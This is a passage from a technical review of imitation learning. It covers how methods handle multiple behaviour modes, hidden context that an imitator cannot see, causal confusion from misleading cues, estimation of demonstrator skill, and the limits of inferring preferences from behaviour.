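With four codes for four goals, the method reached only three of the goals. The entropy of the goals reached was 0.74, close to the 0.75 expected if two codes led to the same goal. Longhini and colleagues explain that their inference network can treat small differences in position as separate modes. The objective allows this because two slightly different paths to one goal can make their codes as easy to recognise as paths to two goals would. Spare codes solved the problem for one method and made it worse for the other, so knowing the true number of modes isn't enough to choose the number of codes. These counts were made after the fine-tuning, which may itself have caused some goals to be lost.

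A version of the Avoiding task shows how much variety fine-tuning can remove. The original diffusion policy handled 20 of the 24 paths reliably. Four ordinary fine-tuning methods raised success to between 98 and 100 per cent but left between one and about six paths. The three methods that could use the codes kept between seven and ten paths with them, at 94 to 100 per cent success, which is a clear improvement but still loses at least half of the original 20. A motion planner generated these demonstrations, so the test does not show whether the codes would find differences between people.

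### Routing between experts

A policy can also divide the work among several networks, called experts, with a router that sets how much each one contributes. In *LAR-MoE*, Rodriguez, Li and colleagues (2026) train such a router without labels and claim that it implicitly learns the phases of a task.

In the first of two training stages, a teacher network receives the current observation and the next chunk of demonstrated actions, and produces a code from which a decoder rebuilds the chunk. A student network learns to predict the teacher's code from the observation alone. In the second stage, the student is frozen and a router turns its code into weights for 16 experts, each of which predicts a chunk. The policy outputs the weighted average of these chunks. An extra loss encourages observations with similar codes to use similar experts, which helps keep the router from using only a few experts.

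This arrangement limits what the experts can represent. The student minimises squared error, so if people go left and right equally often from the same observation, it predicts the average of the two codes, and the router receives no information about which way a person went. The experts can represent phases of a task more easily, because a camera image usually shows whether the robot has already grasped something.

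Rodriguez and colleagues tested the policy on a surgical task with five phases, in which a robot grasps a section of bowel that the surgeon indicates, waits, and then stretches it. On an artificial bowel, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, the same as an earlier mixture of experts that had phase labels. ACT succeeded in 10. On pig tissue, which it had not trained on, the new policy succeeded in 9 of 20. This is good evidence that the routing is useful without labels, at least on the artificial bowel.

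There is much less evidence about phases, and it comes mainly from one randomly selected attempt on pig tissue. Rodriguez and colleagues plot the most active expert during that attempt beside a surgeon's division into phases. They call the similarity strong but give no score. They also show, over ten attempts on each material, that experts specialise in particular regions of space. This spatial specialisation could explain the similarity, because the instrument is in different places in different phases. The experts most active during the approach and the grasp also differed between the artificial bowel and the pig tissue, although the phases were the same, so the router's choice of expert must also depend on appearance.

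A proper test of the claim would calculate the AMI between the most active expert and the surgeon's labels over all the attempts. It would help to calculate the AMI for a simple division by instrument position too, since the router should score higher if it has learned phases.

### Actions inferred from video

Latent action models use an encoder to infer a code for an unseen action from two successive video frames. The code may instead describe background movement, as in the simplified model by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, because predicting the next frame does not require distinguishing movement that somebody controls from other movement.

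*Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of recordings with actions to link the codes to robot actions. Its system, GLAM, has a second encoder that turns the robot's state and recorded action into a code, and a decoder that must recover the action from that code. When a recording has both video and actions, training pulls the code inferred from video towards the one inferred from the action, but not the reverse, so ambiguous video can't distort the codes that come from real actions. GLAM then labels all the recordings with codes and trains a policy to predict them by behaviour cloning.

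To check the codes, Wang and colleagues inferred them from recordings of a real robot arm, a simulated one and a simulated hand-held gripper. They then decoded the codes into commands for the simulated arm, which reproduced the original movements. The codes must therefore contain a good deal of information about control, but this visual demonstration does not show how much else they contain. Across five tasks, with 100 labelled demonstrations for each, policies trained on the codes improved success by an average of 48 per cent over the alternatives.

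Wang and colleagues also replaced the camera image with a mask showing only the object the robot was handling, and transfer between the data sources improved further. This could mean that codes from full images include distractions, but a mask is also easier to learn from. A more direct test would use recordings with known actions and a moving background, and measure separately how well the codes predict the actions and the background motion.

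Even a code that captures control perfectly would not describe a demonstrator's style, because GLAM is designed to give the same code to actions with the same effect. Two people who move a cube along the same path should therefore receive the same codes, even if they hold it differently. If they choose different paths, their sequences of codes differ, and the cloned policy still has to represent that choice.

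## What if the variation comes from something the imitator cannot see?

A building has two exit doors, only one of which is safe. An expert reads a note that names the safe door and goes through it. The note names the left door on half of all days and the right door on the other half. The recordings show which door the expert opened, but not the note. They look to a learning program like recordings of drivers who pass on either side, with two equally common modes, but here the difference comes from hidden context.

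An imitator that matches the expert's frequencies opens each door half the time. Its choice has no connection with the note, so it succeeds on half of all days, while the expert always succeeds. A latent code *c* doesn't change this. The algorithm draws the code at random, so the code is independent of the note and the success rate is

$$\sum_c p(c)\Big[\tfrac12\,\pi(\text{left}\mid c)+\tfrac12\,\pi(\text{right}\mid c)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

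because the two probabilities in the brackets add up to 1. InfoGAIL could learn one code for each door, with the full 1 bit of information between code and behaviour, and still fail half the time. The code restores the variety in the recordings but not the expert's competence.

If the notes are uneven, variety can even be harmful. If the note names the left door on 80 per cent of days, an imitator that matches this frequency succeeds $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ per cent of the time. An imitator with mode collapse, which always opens the left door, does better and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

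A driver's style differs from the note in two ways. Any style is acceptable, so choosing one at random does no harm. Style also persists, so Burn-InfoGAIL could infer it from the opening stretch of a drive. An encoder could also infer a past day's note from that day's recording, but this gives no information about today's note.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Memory can help if the hidden context lasts. Suppose the visitor makes many trips in a day, the same note applies all day, and choosing the wrong door is unpleasant but not fatal. After each trip, a lamp flashes green or red to show whether the door was right, and the lamp is correct 75 per cent of the time. The expert opens the door named in the note on 90 per cent of trips.

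Behavioural cloning with memory learns to predict the expert's next action from all earlier actions and lamp signals. In the recordings, the earlier actions are good evidence about the note, since an expert who opens the left door has probably read "left". But when the imitator acts by itself, it picks its first door at random. That choice contains no information about the note, yet the policy treats it as if the expert had made it.

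Say the imitator opens the left door and the lamp flashes red. Going by the lamp alone, the odds that the note names the left door are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. If the policy also counts its own action as evidence, the odds become

$$(0.9\times0.25):(0.1\times0.75)=3:1$$

or 75 per cent. The imitator has become more confident in the left door after a signal that it was probably wrong. It opens the same door again with probability 0.7, when the correct figure is 0.3. A second red flash after a second left-hand trip raises the odds to 9 to 1.

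Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model of an expert who knows where the prize is predicts with certainty that the box it has just picked at random holds the prize. They trace the error to causes. The location of the prize causes the expert's choice, but it does not cause the imitator's. The imitator should therefore treat its own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which carries no information about what came before it. With $\theta$ for the hidden context and $o_t$ for the response to action $a_t$, the correct calculation is

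$$P(\theta\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(o_i\mid a_i,\theta)$$

The cloned policy in effect multiplies each term by $\pi_E(a_i\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken that action.

Ortega and colleagues also used a slot machine with five arms, where the expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time. They show three runs of 20 pulls for each calculation. In one run with the mistaken calculation, the imitator pulled the third arm 19 times, although the first was best. With the correct calculation, the imitator had mostly settled on the best arm by the last five pulls in all three runs.

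More data doesn't remove the error, and a better expert makes it worse. Suppose that the expert errs with probability $\epsilon$, the lamp errs with probability $\delta$, and the imitator is already nearly certain of the wrong door. The log-odds in favour of that door then change on each trip by an average of

$$(1-2\epsilon)\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}-(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

This is positive whenever the expert's error rate is lower than the lamp's. With rates of 10 and 25 per cent respectively, it is about 1.2 nats, so the imitator may never switch.

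Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in a five-armed version (*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, 2022). After 2,000 pulls, an imitator that counted its own actions as evidence either matched the expert or did much worse, and a small change in one error rate could switch the result. An imitator that used the correct calculation matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

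When the hidden variable is the demonstrator's style, the same mistake is useful. A policy that treats its own first pass on the left as evidence of a driver who passes on the left will keep doing so, rather than mixing the two styles. Whether a policy should treat its own past actions as evidence therefore depends on what the hidden variable is, and it may not be possible to tell that from the recordings.

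### Finding out the hidden context

One remedy is to let the imitator act and ask the expert what they would have done at each point. After a left-hand trip and a red flash, an expert who has read "right" answers "right". Training on these answers teaches the policy how to respond to lamps that follow its own choices. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced to deal with compounding errors, works this way. Ortega and colleagues show that a similar procedure gives the correct calculation in the limit. The remedy needs an expert who knows the hidden context and is available during training.

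Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, avoid asking the expert. The imitator first explores, and an inference network *q* guesses the hidden context from the exploration so far, $\tau_{:t}$. A second network *p* uses this guess, $\hat\theta$, to predict how the environment will respond. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\hat\theta\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\hat\theta)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\hat\theta\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(\hat\theta\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

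where the second term discourages unnecessary changes to the guess. The exploring policy doesn't know the true context, so *q* cannot learn to read it from the choice of action and has to rely on the environment's responses. The trained *q* then labels the expert's recordings, and behavioural cloning learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\hat\theta)$ from them. When the imitator acts, it updates its guess after every step.

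Unlike InfoGAIL's code, which has to account for differences in the policy's behavior, this code has to account for differences in how the environment behaves. It would capture an icy road but not a habit of passing on the left, so a dataset with both kinds of variation needs both kinds of code.

Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks. In one, a spacecraft's left and right engine controls may be swapped, and only the expert knows whether they are. Their method clearly beat cloning with memory on all three tasks, matched DAgger on two and came close to it on the third. GAIL should in theory cope with hidden context because it trains on its own behaviour, but it beat cloning only on the spacecraft task and did worse than cloning on the other two. The experts were trained policies that could supply unlimited demonstrations, so the test conditions were more favourable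 than those of a project with a few hundred human recordings.

Memory alone did not help in similar tests by Swamy and colleagues. In one, a simulated robot had to run at a hidden target speed and observed only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps sharply reduced its reward, while DAgger showed no comparable drop.

This works only if the environment's responses eventually reveal the context and early mistakes do no lasting damage. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an imitator trained on its own behaviour can match the expert's average reward over a long enough period. If the visitor needs ten random trips to identify the door, the visitor succeeds about four fewer times than the expert, which is 4 per cent of 100 trips but only 0.4 per cent of 1,000. The guarantee doesn't help in the original example, where the visitor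 leaves only once and the wrong door is dangerous.

Recordings alone are enough only under much stronger assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues' proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, each containing every action in every state infinitely often. In the door example, the expert must sometimes open the wrong door, because otherwise the recordings don't show how the lamp behaves after a mistake. Another recording in which the expert opened the other door can't supply this information, because the note was probably different that day.

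Hidden context may also change during a task, as when a car drives from an icy stretch of road onto a dry one. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a fixed context excludes this. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider hidden context together with noise that neither the expert nor the imitator observes. For example, a gust of wind might push the car and jerk the driver's hands at once, making the jerk look like a response to the car's new position. Their method uses earlier parts of the trajectory as instruments, quantities that help predict the current state but are unrelated to the current noise. It outperformed existing causal methods on continuous control tasks, including simulated robots. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*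 (2026) presents the same framework and notes that it lets the context vary within an episode. A non-exhaustive search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that tests these remedies on recordings of real people.

### When is imitation possible at all?

Matching the expert's frequencies fails with the note but works with a style, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a general test that separates the two cases. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let *X* be the action, *Y* the unobserved reward, and *Z* a set of observed variables that the imitator may use. After removing the arrows that leave *X*, the test asks whether

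$$Y\perp X\mid Z$$

meaning that once *Z* is known, the diagram leaves no remaining link between action and reward. If some *Z* passes, copying $P(x\mid z)$ reproduces the expert's distribution of rewards. If none does, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success.

In the two-door example, the note affects both the expert's choice and which door is safe. Nothing observed blocks this link, so the test fails. If both doors are safe and the note only expresses a whim, the note no longer affects the reward, and copying how often the expert chooses each door is enough.

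Zhang and colleagues give the example of drone recordings of a highway. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide when to accelerate or brake. In their simplified version, each variable has two possible values and the driver always earns a reward of 1. A policy that exactly copies the recorded probabilities averages 0.5, the same as the imitator without the note.

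Using more of the observed variables can also make imitation worse. In a test based on highway recordings, the imitator could observe the speed of the car in front and whether a car to the left was braking. It could not observe the weather, which affected both the left car's braking and the reward. Copying the driver's response to speed alone almost reproduced the distribution of rewards, with an error of 0.002. Using both variables raised the error to 0.29. The researchers chose the causal diagram that the variables in this test followed, but someone with ordinary recordings would have to justify the diagram.

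When the test fails, an intermediate result sometimes helps. Suppose that the action affects the reward only through whether the visitor gets out within a minute, which the recordings show. If the left door would achieve this on 90 per cent of days, the right door on 40 per cent, and the experts manage it on 70 per cent, an imitator can match them by choosing the left door 60 per cent of the time:

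$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.4=0.7$$

The left door alone would be quicker, but the imitator doesn't know that quicker is better. The method also requires that the effect of each door can be calculated from the recordings, despite the hidden influences. It does not work in the original example, where the expert succeeds every time and each door is safe on only half the days, so no mixture of the two doors will match the expert.

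### Relying on the wrong visible cue

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a policy that relies on the light does not start braking. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to use other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives well.

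They reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In the video game Pong, the extra input improved predictions on unused recordings and lowered the score in play. They also cite a driving test by other researchers, in a realistic video game, with and without a history of the car's movements:

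| Inputs | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.83 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.99 | 269 | 3.4 |

A policy that relies on the previous action tends to repeat itself, just as the visitor with memory keeps opening the same door. If the previous action is only a misleading cue, one can remove it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets this cue without any interaction with the environment. But in the two-door example, the imitator needs to remember its action, because a red flash after a left-hand trip means the opposite of one after a right-hand trip. Removing the whole history returns the success rate to one half.

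When nobody knows which cue is misleading, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs. They then find the right subset by comparing rewards in the environment, or by asking an expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires neither rewards nor expert answers. It varies the starting state to find inputs that can safely be hidden. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, and they tested it on two simple simulated control systems. None of these methods can supply a cause that is missing from the inputs.

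### Preference, skill or belief?

An algorithm might correctly recover two groups of visitors, one that opens the left door and one that opens the right. The same grouping could arise because the groups like different exits, because they read different notes, or because one group misread a note that both were given. A good imitator would offer both exits in the first case, find out which note is right in the second, and copy only the competent group in the third.

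Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that the difference is skill. Their method, ILEED, needs to know who made each recording but not how good that person is. For a choice among $|A|$ actions, it models demonstrator *i* as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\rho_i(s)$ is the person's expertise in state *s*, between 0 for random actions and 1 for perfect ones. Expertise can depend on the state because one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Training finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable.

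Suppose the imitator can now see the note, and that Anna follows it 95 per cent of the time and Ben 65 per cent. The best policy might always follow the note, with expertise of 0.9 for Anna and 0.3 for Ben. Or it might follow the note 95 per cent of the time, with expertise of 1 for Anna and one third for Ben. Both explanations fit exactly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear when the same skills matter in many related states, provided that the method is given the relationships between the states in advance.

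The model still cannot separate skill from preference. If both doors are safe, and nine people always go left while a tenth always goes right, the model fits best when $\pi^*$ always goes left and the tenth person has no expertise at all. That person is perfectly consistent, but the model can represent disagreement only as randomness. A similar problem could arise in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which rates unlabelled driving by how well a network trained on a few expert recordings can reconstruct it. A good driver with an unusual style could get a low rating.

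On robomimic's Square task, ILEED averaged 66.4 per cent success over seven combinations of operators, against 61.6 for recurrent cloning. But the pattern of gains doesn't suggest that sorting people by skill was the main reason:

| Operators | Recurrent cloning (%) | ILEED (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
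| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

ILEED gained most when the two operators had similar skill, and gained nothing when all three skill levels were present. Two operators with the same rating may still differ, and each ILEED figure averages only three training runs, so this result is a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

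Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED's expertise estimates against chess ratings. They divided players into five groups by rating and trained ILEED on their endgames without the ratings. The estimates put the groups in the correct order, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two differed by only 0.0001. Chess suits the method because nearly everyone is trying to win and the ratings offer an independent check, whereas drivers who overtake have no common goal or rating.

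Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and error. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly knows only that

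$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any reward function, some planner makes this true. A visitor who always opens the door on the note fits at least three descriptions:

| What the visitor wants | How the visitor chooses |
|---|---|
| Safety | Picks the best option |
| Danger | Picks the worst option for that goal |
| Nothing | Follows the note whatever the reward |

Preferring the simplest description does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the second description is about as simple as the first. The third is hardly longer than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account of a person to take more instructions, because it has to separate goals from a long list of biases.

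One reply is that the result depends on the programming language, since in some languages the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but argue that such languages are contrived. A more practical reply is that we can start with assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share assumptions about what others want and how they err. An algorithm could use these assumptions too, but they have to come from outside the recordings. ILEED, for example, assumes that everyone has the same goal and that errors are random.

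The argument does not affect an imitator that only has to reproduce behaviour, since it can copy a policy without knowing what the person wants. It matters when someone uses a recovered group to decide which behaviour to keep. Further experiments can then narrow the possibilities. If both groups of visitors read the same note and begin to open the same door, they probably differed in belief. If they still choose different doors after showing that they can read the note correctly, preference becomes the more plausible explanation.
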